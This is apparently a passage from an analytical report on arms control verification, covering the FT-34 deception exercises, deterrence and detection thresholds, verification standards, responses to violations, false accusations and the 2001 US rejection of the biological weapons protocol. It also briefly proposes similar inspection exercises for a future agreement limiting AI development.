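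Real evaders may also fail to choose the best route. North Korea let inspectors take samples at Yongbyon, apparently without realising how much they would reveal. Such mistakes make detection more likely than the network predicts, so a monitor that wants to catch violations can treat the calculated score as a cautious estimate in this respect. The score is less reassuring for a monitor that wants to prevent violations, because a government that underestimates the risk may cheat even when the calculation shows that it should comply. A government that needs a weapon quickly may also take a faster route that the monitor thought was too risky for an evader to choose, and so not worth watching.

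## Field exercises in which one team plays the evader

A field exercise can supply some of the detection probabilities that network calculations lack. One team plays the evader at a real site, another team inspects it, and the organisers compare the inspectors' reports with what actually happened there. This provides evidence on things that a paper scenario has to assume, such as how inspectors behave, what a host can conceal in the time available and how often innocent activity looks like a violation.

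In 1962, a US government study group concluded that only field tests could show realistically what inspectors can do. ACDA's *The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (2025), an official history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Johnson, describes the programme that followed, Project Cloud Gap, which the agency ran jointly with the Defense Department.

### How an exercise works

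An exercise needs a host team, an inspection team and umpires. The umpires give some hosts a violation to hide, tell others to behave lawfully, and don't tell the inspectors which are which. Some hosts must be innocent because otherwise inspectors could get a perfect score by accusing everyone.

The scoring rule therefore has to record two rates, the detection probability *d* and the rate of false accusations against innocent hosts, *a*. How far anyone should trust an accusation also depends on *f*, the fraction of cases that are violations:

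share of accusations that are correct = fd ÷ (fd + (1 − f)a)

Organisers have good reason to make violations common in an exercise, since they need enough cases to score and have only a few weeks. If violations are rarer under a real agreement, a larger share of accusations will be false, even if the inspectors are just as skilled.

By the end of the Johnson administration, Cloud Gap and its successor had completed seven field tests. ACDA mentions evasion in describing only two of them. Of the other five, four measured how well inspectors could count or observe conventional forces, and one tried out methods of finding evidence of underground nuclear tests.

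One of the two evasion tests took place at four American missile plants in 1964 and 1965. Some teams of inspectors watched production and others watched shipments, and the hosts tried to deceive both. Inspectors had different degrees of access, and some had to stay at the perimeter, as American inspectors later did at Votkinsk. The agency classified the final report, and the agency's history gives no detection rates.

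### Fake weapons among real ones

The other test, FT-34, has a detailed public record. In the 1960s, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union destroy nuclear weapons and transfer the uranium to peaceful uses. An evader could present fake weapons and keep the real ones, or hand over less uranium-235 than it claimed. ACDA's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports how inspectors dealt with both schemes at four American weapons plants between June and October 1967.

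The organisers mixed 32 fakes with 40 real weapons that were due for retirement. The inspectors, nearly all of them serving military officers, had ten days of training and worked in teams of two or four. They had to call a weapon real unless they could give plausible evidence that it was fake. They made 720 judgments and got 478 right, or about 66 per cent. Team size made little difference to their accuracy, but access made a large one:

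| What inspectors could use | Fakes recognised | Real weapons wrongly called fake | All judgments correct | Classified items revealed in the whole exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External inspection only | 3% | 15% | 48% | 34 |
| The above, plus access doors and Geiger counters | 40% | 10% | 68% | 41 |
| The above, plus more advanced radiation detectors | 53% | 8% | 75% | 60 |
| The above, plus X-ray images | 62% | 5% | 80% | 112 |

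With the least access, the inspectors were right less than 56 per cent of the time, the score they would have achieved by calling every weapon real. ACDA concluded that many of their judgments at this level of access were guesses.

The detection rates also depended on how good the fakes were. The designers built four types. They gave three of them flaws that inspectors should notice at successive levels of access, and intended the fourth, a modified warhead section from a conventional missile, to pass at every level. They therefore expected inspectors with X-rays to recognise 75 per cent of the fakes. A real evader would have no reason to use the flawed types, so the 62 per cent that inspectors achieved is probably higher than the rate they would achieve against a careful evader.

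The rate of false accusations at the highest level of access looks low, but it would cause trouble under a treaty. By the formula above, about 91 per cent of the accusations at that level were correct, partly because 44 per cent of the weapons were fake. If only one weapon in 20 had been fake, only about 39 per cent of the same inspectors' accusations would have been correct.

After the field test, five teams of specialists from weapons laboratories judged the same types of weapon from written descriptions. With the information available at the third level of access, they recognised only 23 per cent of the fakes, compared with 53 per cent in the field, but made no false accusations. The officers may have noticed things at the plants that the descriptions left out, or they may have been more willing to accuse. The specialists identified every weapon correctly only when the paper exercise gave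 them full access to the dismantling, which nobody had tried in the field.

The field test also showed how inspectors' habits change with practice. One group took an average of 26 minutes per weapon on its first batch and 16 on its second. When inspectors with X-rays saw a type of weapon they had already examined, they checked that it looked the same instead of repeating the full record. This saves time, but an evader could exploit it by presenting real weapons first.

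### Tampering in the host's laboratory

The scheme to hand over less uranium-235 was much harder to detect. Inspectors analysed samples of uranium and plutonium in laboratories that the plants controlled. In 187 of 504 operations, the laboratory staff secretly substituted material or used altered equipment. The inspectors caught them seven times (about 4 per cent), mostly because equipment failed or the staff made mistakes. In one case, a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that somebody had changed part of an instrument overnight, not realising that this was significant. The organisers then briefed the technicians better, and there were no more slips of that kind. A final team of three professional scientists missed all 12 evasions it faced.

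ACDA's report draws two different conclusions from these results. Its summary calls a 4 per cent detection rate a substantial risk for the evader, but a later chapter says that a host can easily deceive inspectors in its own laboratory. The first conclusion has some basis, because an evader that tampered with 17 operations would have an even chance of being caught if each carried an independent 4 per cent risk. But the second is safer for a monitor to assume, because the hosts learned from their failures and a real evader could practise before the inspectors arrived.

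Laboratory specialists thought such tampering could make uranium appear to contain about 5 per cent more uranium-235 than it did. The United States had asked the Soviet Union to transfer 40,000 kilograms, so a 5 per cent overstatement could have hidden a shortfall of about 1,900 kilograms.

Weighing everything before and after dismantling did not provide a useful check. The inspectors' totals for one batch differed by up to 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms). That was about 3 per cent of the weight of an average batch, but about 93 per cent of the weight of the nuclear material recovered from one. ACDA blamed inaccurate scales, different record-keeping at the four plants, losses during smelting and inspectors' arithmetic errors.

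### What the test changed

ACDA recommended that inspectors analyse the material in a laboratory under their complete control. It also wanted a special plant for the dismantling, because existing plants revealed too many secrets. For example, empty shipping containers showed the dimensions of weapon parts. One team collected a tiny radioactive sample from an area the host had cleaned, and analysis of the sample revealed classified information. Inspectors used similar evidence against North Korea 25 years later.

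ACDA estimated that a special plant would have reduced the number of classified items revealed from 34 to one at the lowest level of access, but only from 112 to 59 at the highest, because X-rays would still have shown the weapons' internal design. Inspectors would therefore still have had to choose between protecting the host's secrets and being reasonably sure that the weapons were real.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, had doubted from the start that the test was worth doing. In the Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), an official explains that the government had decided it would not matter whether the weapons were real, as long as each country transferred the agreed amount of nuclear material. The staff also expected few surprises, and afterwards saw no reason to change their minds.

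The laboratory results weaken the commission's argument. If only the amount of material matters, the agreement depends on measuring it correctly, and the inspectors had missed 96 per cent of the attempts to falsify those measurements. ACDA drew the opposite lesson about surprises. FT-34 had shown that planners could not anticipate every problem, so the agency recommended another full test, with the actual plants and weapon types, before any foreign inspection.

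The Soviet Union had repeatedly rejected the American proposals, so there was no agreement to apply the recommendations to. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, the test led American officials to conclude that verifying dismantlement without revealing secrets was difficult and perhaps impossible with the methods of the time.

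### Rehearsals with a cooperative host

Many other exercises have tested procedures without an opponent. The largest of the Cloud Gap series was First Look, which Britain and the United States held in southern England from June to September 1968. It tested ways to verify an imaginary treaty limiting ground and air forces. Several inspection systems, using observers, aircraft and unattended sensors, each surveyed the whole area independently.

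While First Look was still under way, *Eagle eyes look for illegal arms* (Horeb, 1968) reported that two-man crews were tracking 30,000 British troops across 2,000 square miles (about 5,200 square kilometres). After seven weeks, a representative of the exercise said it had shown that checking a treaty did not require large numbers of inspectors. That claim was premature, because ACDA's account does not mention any attempt to hide forces, and small teams that can count troops in the open may not be able to find a hidden unit.

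The British government was more cautious. According to Hansard (1968), the record of parliamentary debates, a minister told Parliament in October that it was too soon to draw conclusions. When a member asked in November for the findings to be published, the minister promised only to consider how to make them widely known (Hansard, 1968).

Later rehearsals helped former opponents learn to work together. *Eastern Mock Inspections* describes American officers travelling to Moscow with a German colleague in December 1991 to arrange practice inspections under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The United States had no territory in the treaty area, so it needed Germany to provide sites. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes an exercise for the nuclear test ban, for which American and Russian specialists each wrote a scenario. A tabletop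 exercise can expose disagreements about procedure, but participants do not have to find anything on the ground.

Allies have also practised verifying nuclear warheads. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) covers 15 years of joint work, including exercises in the kind of managed access that chemical inspections allow. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Wirz, 2023) reports on a Swiss experiment that included a device for confirming that nuclear weapons are absent. Confirming absence is easier than inspecting a warhead in one respect, because an honest host has no weapon design to protect.

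Of these exercises, therefore, only the missile-plant test and FT-34 are known to have included attempts to deceive the inspectors. First Look, the inspections arranged in 1991, the tabletop exercise and the British-American series were mainly rehearsals. A rehearsal can show that inspectors know the procedures and have the right equipment, but even a successful one does not provide a detection probability for an evasion network.

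### When an honest host obstructs inspectors

FT-34 tested deception but, by design, excluded harassment of the inspectors. Harassment can make a big difference, as real inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention show. Smithson describes serious friction when international inspectors began visiting American chemical weapons sites in 1997, even though governments had tried out procedures in national trial inspections while negotiating the treaty and the United States had years of experience with other agreements.

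During one early visit, the inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their American hosts refused to lend them one or let them buy one nearby, because the replacement would not be approved equipment. On another occasion, officials rejected equipment because the name of the tape sealing it did not match the name on the approved list. Cooperation later improved, and the hosts lent the inspectors some equipment.

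The inspectors wanted to tag enough munitions to check the American declaration, and to test the contents of some of them later. The Americans offered two per storage building, and the two sides settled on three. Smithson argues that buildings holding two different chemical agents needed at least six. If one munition in ten had the wrong contents, testing three at random would find at least one of these about 27 per cent of the time, and testing six about 47 per cent.

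The Americans had reasons for these limits, including the cost and safety of sampling, and Smithson does not suggest that they were hiding munitions. Their conduct shows that honest hosts can also obstruct inspectors, so obstruction is weak evidence of cheating. An exercise would be more realistic if the umpires told some innocent hosts to obstruct and some guilty ones to cooperate.

### Applying the results to real evaders

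Even a good adversarial exercise differs from a real attempt to cheat. FT-34 took about 43 person-years, but normal production at the plants had priority, and ACDA called the exercise's laboratory evasions relatively unsophisticated. A state could spend years preparing better ones. But the plant staff faced no penalty if inspectors caught them, so they could try schemes that a government might consider too risky. The inspectors could also make false accusations without causing a diplomatic crisis.

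Cost limits how many situations an exercise can cover. ACDA hoped to extend its results with VISTA, a computer model that would simulate inspections of conventional forces. The agency planned to compare the model with field results before using it for new conditions. That check is important because a model that reproduces one exercise may still fail elsewhere, as the computer codes for underground explosions did at Azgir.

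Parties to an agreement limiting AI development could run the same kind of exercise before relying on inspections of data centres. Umpires would give some operators a prohibited training run to hide and others only lawful work, including large jobs that might look suspicious. Inspectors would report what they believed was running and how sure they were. The operators should come from organisations that know the equipment well, since the laboratory staff in FT-34 deceived even professional scientists on their own instruments. A more ambitious version would be an officially run AI project that imitates a covert one.

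Organisers could also test the monitoring equipment separately. In 1968, ACDA began testing a tamper-resistant data link intended to carry readings from unattended sensors at nuclear sites. Specialists were to study the link for weaknesses, then try to exploit them in a simulated nuclear facility. Equipment that reports on the use of AI chips would need similar testing, because it would operate for long periods in buildings the evader controls.

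## How much detection is enough to deter

A field exercise or a network calculation can produce a detection probability, but whether that probability is enough to deter cheating also depends on how much the evader would gain and what it expects to happen if caught.

### The evader's choice

Let *G* be the value of a successful violation to the evader, *L* its loss if the monitor catches it and the other parties respond, and *p* the detection probability. If complying is worth zero and every detection brings a response, the average value of cheating is

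(1 − p)G − pL

Cheating does not pay when this is negative, which means

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If *L* is four times *G*, the evader should comply once *p* exceeds 0.2. A regime that misses almost four violations in five can therefore deter cheating, as long as a heavy penalty always follows detection.

Governments do not always respond, however. Suppose they answer only a fraction *r* of the violations they detect, and the evader keeps its gain the rest of the time. The condition becomes

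p > G ÷ (r(G + L))

| Loss if caught and answered | Detection needed if all detections are answered | If half are answered | If a quarter are answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 0.5 | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| Four times the gain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Nine times the gain | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Doubling the chance of a response halves the detection probability the regime needs, so a credible threat to respond can replace a good deal of monitoring.

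Nobody can measure *G*, *L* or *r* for a real government. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* accepts that mathematical models of cheating can describe some decisions in general terms, but calls them hopelessly inadequate for real verification problems because they oversimplify. The inequality is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for setting an inspection budget.

### Why the monitor asks for more

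The Office of Technology Assessment explained the same choice with a frozen river. A treaty requires each country to stay on its own bank, but one may be tempted to cross the ice. Thin ice stands for good monitoring, deep water for severe consequences and the far bank for the gain from cheating. If the water is deep and the far bank has nothing worth taking, countries will not cross even when the ice is fairly thick, meaning that monitoring is fairly weak.

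A country worried about evasion has to guess how the other side sees the risk and the reward, so it may insist on a much higher chance of detection than deterrence requires. Under the inequality, a 0.2 chance of detection is enough to deter an evader that expects to lose four times what it could gain. A monitor that fears the gain may be four times the loss will demand a 0.8 chance.

The monitor also has reason to want more detection than deterrence requires, because it suffers the consequences if deterrence fails. SIPRI contrasts a monitor that wants a 90 per cent chance of detection with an evader that might be deterred by a 30 per cent chance. The 0.1 and 0.9 criteria for hiding a test in an earthquake show a similar gap. A regime whose chance of detection falls in this gap may deter cheating but still fail to reassure the legislators who must approve the treaty.

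This gap affected a 1987 dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and seismologists could estimate Soviet yields to within a factor of two, with 95 per cent confidence. A Defense Department official told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300.

The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading and calculated the odds that a Soviet planner would face. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the chance of two such tests both being measured that low was about one in 1,600. Random error could also make a test look larger than it was. Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at the Livermore weapons laboratory, told senators that a 300-kiloton test might look like 450 or 500. An evader can exploit an error only if it always makes tests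 look smaller and the evader knows that it does.

The official had still identified a real difficulty. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that an illegal test could measure above 150 kilotons and still be too close to the limit for anyone to credibly call it a violation.

### Standards from certainty to acceptable risk

The most demanding standard is certainty. SIPRI uses the name "metaphysical school" for those who want proof that the other side is not cheating, and quotes their saying, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." No evidence can meet this standard, because an inspection that finds nothing could also mean that the concealment succeeded. Adding inspectors increases the cost but never satisfies these critics.

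In the 1970s, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations asked instead whether verification was "adequate". A treaty passed this test if the United States was highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them (Woolf 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that this put the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because any cheating large enough to matter would be visible. When a senator questioned whether "adequate" was good enough, Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative, which for a treaty is having no limits at all.

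The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union might break rules even when it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would be harmed politically if it seemed to tolerate this, so they wanted to detect minor violations too. SIPRI describes a related "legalistic" view that ignoring small violations makes it harder to insist on compliance in important matters. If evaders learn from small cases, each unanswered violation lowers their estimate of *r*.

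The two standards were closer in practice than their names suggest. Paul Nitze's test at the INF Treaty hearings, which Hafemeister quotes in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, was that if the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should detect the violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This is almost the same as the standard of the 1970s. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition but added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

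Nitze's test depends on time as well as probability. Suppose a regime has a 30 per cent chance each year of detecting a secret programme that needs five years to become militarily significant. Its chance of detecting the programme within that time is 83 per cent. If the other parties need two years to respond, they must detect it in the first three years, and the chance of doing so is 66 per cent. If the evader can finish in one year, the same regime fails the test.

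A standard based only on deterrence requires the least inspection, because the risk of detection only has to be high enough to make cheating unattractive. The Office of Technology Assessment and SIPRI both described this reasoning, but US officials defending a treaty usually promised more. Under the sampling formula for chemical munitions, if one munition in 100 is illegal, inspectors need 23 random tests for a 20 per cent chance of finding one, 161 for 80 per cent and 459 for 99 per cent, and they must test every munition to be certain.

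A state with nothing to gain from cheating does not need to be deterred. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made this argument in 2002 for a treaty with Russia that had no verification provisions. According to Woolf, Rumsfeld said that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty because it only recorded reductions both had already announced. The argument holds only if neither side gains such an interest during the life of the treaty. US law is more cautious. When the State Department judges whether an arms control proposal is verifiable, the U.S. Code requires it to assume that the other side could use any method of concealment the proposal does not expressly prohibit.

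### What counts as significant

Both "adequate" verification and Nitze's test require someone to decide how large a violation has to be before it matters. SIPRI discusses a proposal to end production of material for nuclear weapons that would have treated verification as adequate if it could detect secret production above 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. That limit, equal to one per cent a year, was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown warned that any president who called this adequate would probably be on the front page of *The New York Times*.

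In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, proposed that inspection should increase as arsenals shrink and each hidden weapon matters more. SIPRI objected that demands for verification had since become stricter even though arsenals had grown. This is good evidence that Wiesner's rule does not predict how much verification governments ask for, but weaker evidence against using it to judge how much they need, as the comparison of the START and New START limits suggests.

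Standards can also follow the available equipment. In 1974, American officials considered it adequate to measure Soviet yields to within a factor of two. By the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, which was the accuracy claimed for a new American system that required equipment at the Soviet test site. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that the standard should be based on the protection a country needs rather than the performance of a favoured instrument.

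SIPRI concluded from almost 40 years of experience that the only standard that could sustain a workable system was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response. This is a sensible basis for designing inspections, but it rests on the assumption that a response will follow.

### Iklé's objection

Early test-ban debates concentrated on detecting violations. In the RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters an evader only if the evader fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

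*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes two kinds of military response that Iklé distinguished. A restorative response returns the injured country to the position it would have had without the agreement. The evader then risks little by cheating, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the inequality, *L* is zero, so even certain detection would not make cheating a losing bet. A punitive response leaves the evader worse off than if it had complied, for example through a military build-up.

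But Iklé wrote that a country that punishes a violation must itself accept higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race. He expected governments to hesitate if a strong response would endanger policies they thought more important, and he doubted that people around the world would remember a violation for long. By the 1980s, according to Woolf, many American critics believed that the United States lacked the strength or the will to answer Soviet violations, and that better monitoring therefore could not rescue a treaty.

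Some later tests of verifiability also covered the response to a violation. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) lists three questions, one of which is whether a country has sufficient remedies it can use in time.

### What happened after detection

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, examined four well-documented sets of violations. It found that the threat of detection and response had prevented none of them, and that the parties had resolved only one peacefully.

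That case is also the best evidence for Iklé's objection. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. When the United States signed the treaty, Americans thought such a violation very unlikely because they would almost certainly detect it. They detected it, but Koch and colleagues concluded that Soviet leaders had expected a response they could accept. The United States demanded for more than six years that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, and the Soviet position softened only under Mikhail Gorbachev.

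The other three cases ended worse. Britain and France disagreed about how to enforce German disarmament after the First World War. They had tired of the effort by 1927 and favoured inaction in the 1930s. Iraq's violations of its disarmament obligations after the 1991 Gulf War ended only with the invasion of 2003, and North Korea kept its nuclear programme. Koch and colleagues think the most important factor may be that the violator usually cared more about cheating than the other parties did about stopping it.

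These cases cannot show how often deterrence works, because a study of violations leaves out every government that considered cheating and decided against it. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that critics may call the sample skewed, but reply that agreements nobody has ever violated are rare. But deterrence affects individual decisions, so a treaty that one party broke once may still have prevented many other violations. Even in their cases, fear of detection and of a response somewhat restrained Germany and Iraq.

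Supporters of arms control also dispute how much the known violations mattered. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations were often militarily significant, citing missile-tracking radars and the SS-25 missile. Hafemeister, who worked on arms control treaties for the Senate, answered that the Krasnoyarsk radar would not have helped shoot down American missiles. He also reviewed six INF Treaty violations that the US government reported in 1993, such as moving missiles on the wrong vehicles, and found none militarily significant. Under the same treaty, the Soviet Union had destroyed missiles that could carry 3,154 warheads.

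This is a strong argument that the INF Treaty was worth having, but it does not refute Iklé. In 1990, the United States learned that three Eastern European countries had 72 SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied and not declared. The US government called this a probable violation and pressed for the missiles' destruction. It also told the Senate that delaying the START treaty's benefits over the missiles was not in American interests. That may well have been the right decision, but, as Iklé predicted, the government protected a more valuable policy instead of punishing an evasion.

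Responding to a violation is even harder when an agreement has many members. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's, because a distant violator did not threaten them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have not used its challenge inspections, which suggests a similar reluctance. Roberts found few examples of countries restoring compliance without regime change in the violating state, although he thought many states had complied with their agreements.

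Koch and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which violations are most likely and how to respond to them. This advice is consistent with the inequality, because a response can deter only if the evader expects it before deciding whether to cheat.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor can catch more cheating by acting on weaker evidence, but it will then accuse more innocent parties. The 150-kiloton test limit provides a good example. Suppose that yield estimates have the factor-of-two uncertainty described in 1987, and that their random errors follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale. The monitor must choose how high a measured yield has to be before it makes an accusation:

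| Measured yield that triggers an accusation | Chance of catching one 300-kiloton test | Chance of accusing after one legal 150-kiloton test | Chance of at least one false accusation in 20 legal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 98% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 190 kilotons | 91% | 25% | Over 99% |
| 225 kilotons | 80% | 12% | 92% |
| 300 kilotons | 50% | 2% | 37% |
| 450 kilotons | 12% | Under 0.1% | 2% |

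If the evader's loss would be four times its gain and a response always follows, a 300-kiloton trigger is enough to deter even a single illegal test of that size. Lowering the trigger to 150 kilotons nearly doubles the chance of detecting such a test, but it also makes any one legal test more than 20 times as likely to lead to a false accusation.

The Office of Technology Assessment compared the choice to enforcing a speed limit. Police ignore a reading of 58.7 miles per hour in a 55 zone because speedometers and radar are imprecise, but they ticket a driver at over 65. By the same reasoning, it suggested that a measured yield of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. That line is too low for a long series of tests, because a country that always tested exactly at the limit would almost certainly produce a reading above it within 20 tests.

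False accusations also weaken deterrence. If a country that complies has a probability *a* of suffering the same loss *L* anyway, it has less reason to comply, and the condition becomes

p > (G + aL) ÷ (G + L)

With *L* four times *G*, a 25 per cent risk of wrongful punishment doubles the necessary detection probability from 0.2 to 0.4.

In 1987, President Reagan made a doubtful accusation against the Soviet Union, reporting a "likely" violation of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that six government bodies had split evenly on whether a violation was probable. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office thought it was, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not.

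The disagreement was about how geology affects yield estimates. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada explosions overestimates the yield of tests in colder rock. The formula had already given an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. With the best correction for the Soviet site, estimates for a few tests were still above 150 kilotons, but all were within the random scatter expected from legal tests. American scientists measured a Soviet test directly in 1988, and President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.

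Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Hafemeister also believes politics influenced the charge. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so his account is not independent of its analysis. But the withdrawal of the charge supports his and Paine's view of the evidence.

A doubtful accusation can also make it harder to organise a response to a later violation. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxic "yellow rain" in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts writes that many of them concluded they could not trust American evidence. He adds that some governments may find it easier to argue about the evidence than to help punish the violator.

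## Why the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001

The "yellow rain" dispute was hard to settle partly because the treaty that bans toxin weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, has no inspectors. It prohibits germs and toxins unless a state holds them for peaceful purposes. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. It argued that a determined evader would get past them, while supporters thought even weak measures would be better than none.

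### From the Soviet programme to a draft protocol

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly in institutes that passed as civilian. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme only in 1992.

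Genetic engineering added to the worry. Rosenberg (2001), in *U.S. Stalls BWC Protocol Negotiations*, noted that the convention entered into force just as the technology's potential was becoming apparent. In 1991, the parties set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The experts assessed 21 on-site and off-site measures and concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some could be useful, especially in combination.

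The protocol's measures had to cover "all relevant facilities and activities" and also be as non-intrusive as possible (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Those aims conflict when the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, because an inspector who sees little of a site cannot tell what it is for.

Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001, the delegates had a 343-page text full of disputed passages in brackets. In late March, their chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, issued a 218-page compromise to replace it, according to Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*.

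Tóth's draft required governments to declare certain facilities, including those used for biodefence (research on protection against biological attack) and for work with listed agents. An evader with such a site would have to declare it and draw attention to it, or omit it and risk being caught making a false declaration. Inspectors would make "transparency visits" to randomly chosen declared sites, so an evader using a declared site would need a cover story that could convince specialists. Finally, a party could request an investigation of a suspected facility, an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease, and only these investigations could take inspectors to undeclared sites.

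### Whether the measures would catch an evader

Donald Mahley, the US negotiator, announced the rejection in Geneva on 25 July 2001. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the full text. Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would do little to deter a state seeking biological weapons. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and their number and locations kept changing. The draft would cover an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness" and added that most visits would be in countries unlikely to be cheating.

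The effect depends on whether a weapons programme needs the kinds of facility that must be declared. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 200 and receives five random visits a year. A secret programme placed at random among the 10,000 has a 0.05 per cent chance of a visit each year, and an evader that deliberately chooses an undeclared site has no chance of a random visit. But an evader that needs one of the 200 declared sites faces a 2.5 per cent chance each year, or about 22 per cent over ten years. Mahley thought a weapons programme could do without the declared kinds of facility, arguing that almost any biological facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work.

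Mahley contrasted this with the chemical industry, where he said the relevant plants were few and recognisable enough for inspectors to visit each one regularly. The contrast was real, but he overstated it, because each year inspectors visited only a small fraction of the chemical plants outside the treaty's three lists.

He also claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. The inspections in Iraq are evidence against so broad a claim. In 1995, after UN inspectors confronted it with imports it could not explain, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme. But those inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed after a war, and they still needed four years. Their success does not show that the much weaker visits in Tóth's draft would have uncovered such a programme.

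Industry experts convened by the Stimson Center agreed that the draft was weak but thought that verification was possible. This contradicted Mahley's view that no modification could make the protocol achieve its objectives.

The evidence on outbreaks is also mixed. Mahley regarded the effects of a weapons programme as one of the less ambiguous signs of a threat, and criticised delegations that wanted to restrict investigations of disease. Meselson, the Harvard biochemist who had served on the 1994 chemical weapons panel, describes how investigators struggled even with full access when members of a religious cult in the United States spread bacteria that made about 750 people ill. Officials took a year to establish that the outbreak was not natural, and did so only because the cult's leader himself called for an investigation. Meselson's own team showed that the victims at Sverdlovsk had been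 downwind of the military site, but only after it gained access in the 1990s, more than a decade after the accident, once the Russian government had stopped resisting.

### Biodefence and company secrets

Mahley's second argument was that the protocol would endanger biodefence. The United States had described a larger biodefence programme than any other participant, so it had the most to lose. Full declarations could reveal sensitive work, but exempting some facilities would let an evader hide weapons research in them.

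In September 2001, news reports revealed secret American biodefence projects, which made the argument look both stronger and more self-interested. A Pentagon spokeswoman said that keeping the projects confidential had "absolutely not" been a reason for rejecting the draft. But according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, she named the difficulty of doing biodefence work under the protocol as its main problem. The White House said the work was legal, but Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, disputed its reading of the convention.

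American officials and a former government lawyer disagreed about these projects even though the officials knew their purpose. Foreign inspectors would have found the projects even harder to judge, which supports Mahley's doubts about what a visit can establish. The difficulty also strengthens the case for declaring biodefence work, because other governments may otherwise mistake it for a weapons programme and start their own.

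The third argument was that visits could expose commercial secrets. A visitor could learn a company's capacity, and therefore its expected sales, or see how it had arranged its production line. The draft let companies restrict what inspectors saw, but Mahley thought these protections were insufficient. He also feared that using them would look suspicious and encourage unfounded allegations.

Experience with the chemical treaty suggests that Mahley exaggerated the danger. Tucker's review of the treaty's first ten years found no significant breach of confidentiality, although biological companies may have more to hide in the layout of a plant. Several governments had also held trial visits to biological facilities. Mahley weakened his own point about suspicion later in the same speech, when he defended legal conditions that the United States needed for ratification. He conceded that other states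 could abuse these conditions, but said that any abuse would be obvious to an objective observer. If observers could recognise abuse so easily, they should also have been able to recognise a company's honest use of its protections.

Critics could fairly object that the United States was rejecting a weakness it had helped to create. Mahley acknowledged that the draft contained a number of the biodefence protections his government had demanded. But he could consistently call the same visits both useless and dangerous, because a short visit can reveal a plant's size and layout without revealing whether its owner intends to make weapons.

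### What to compare the draft with

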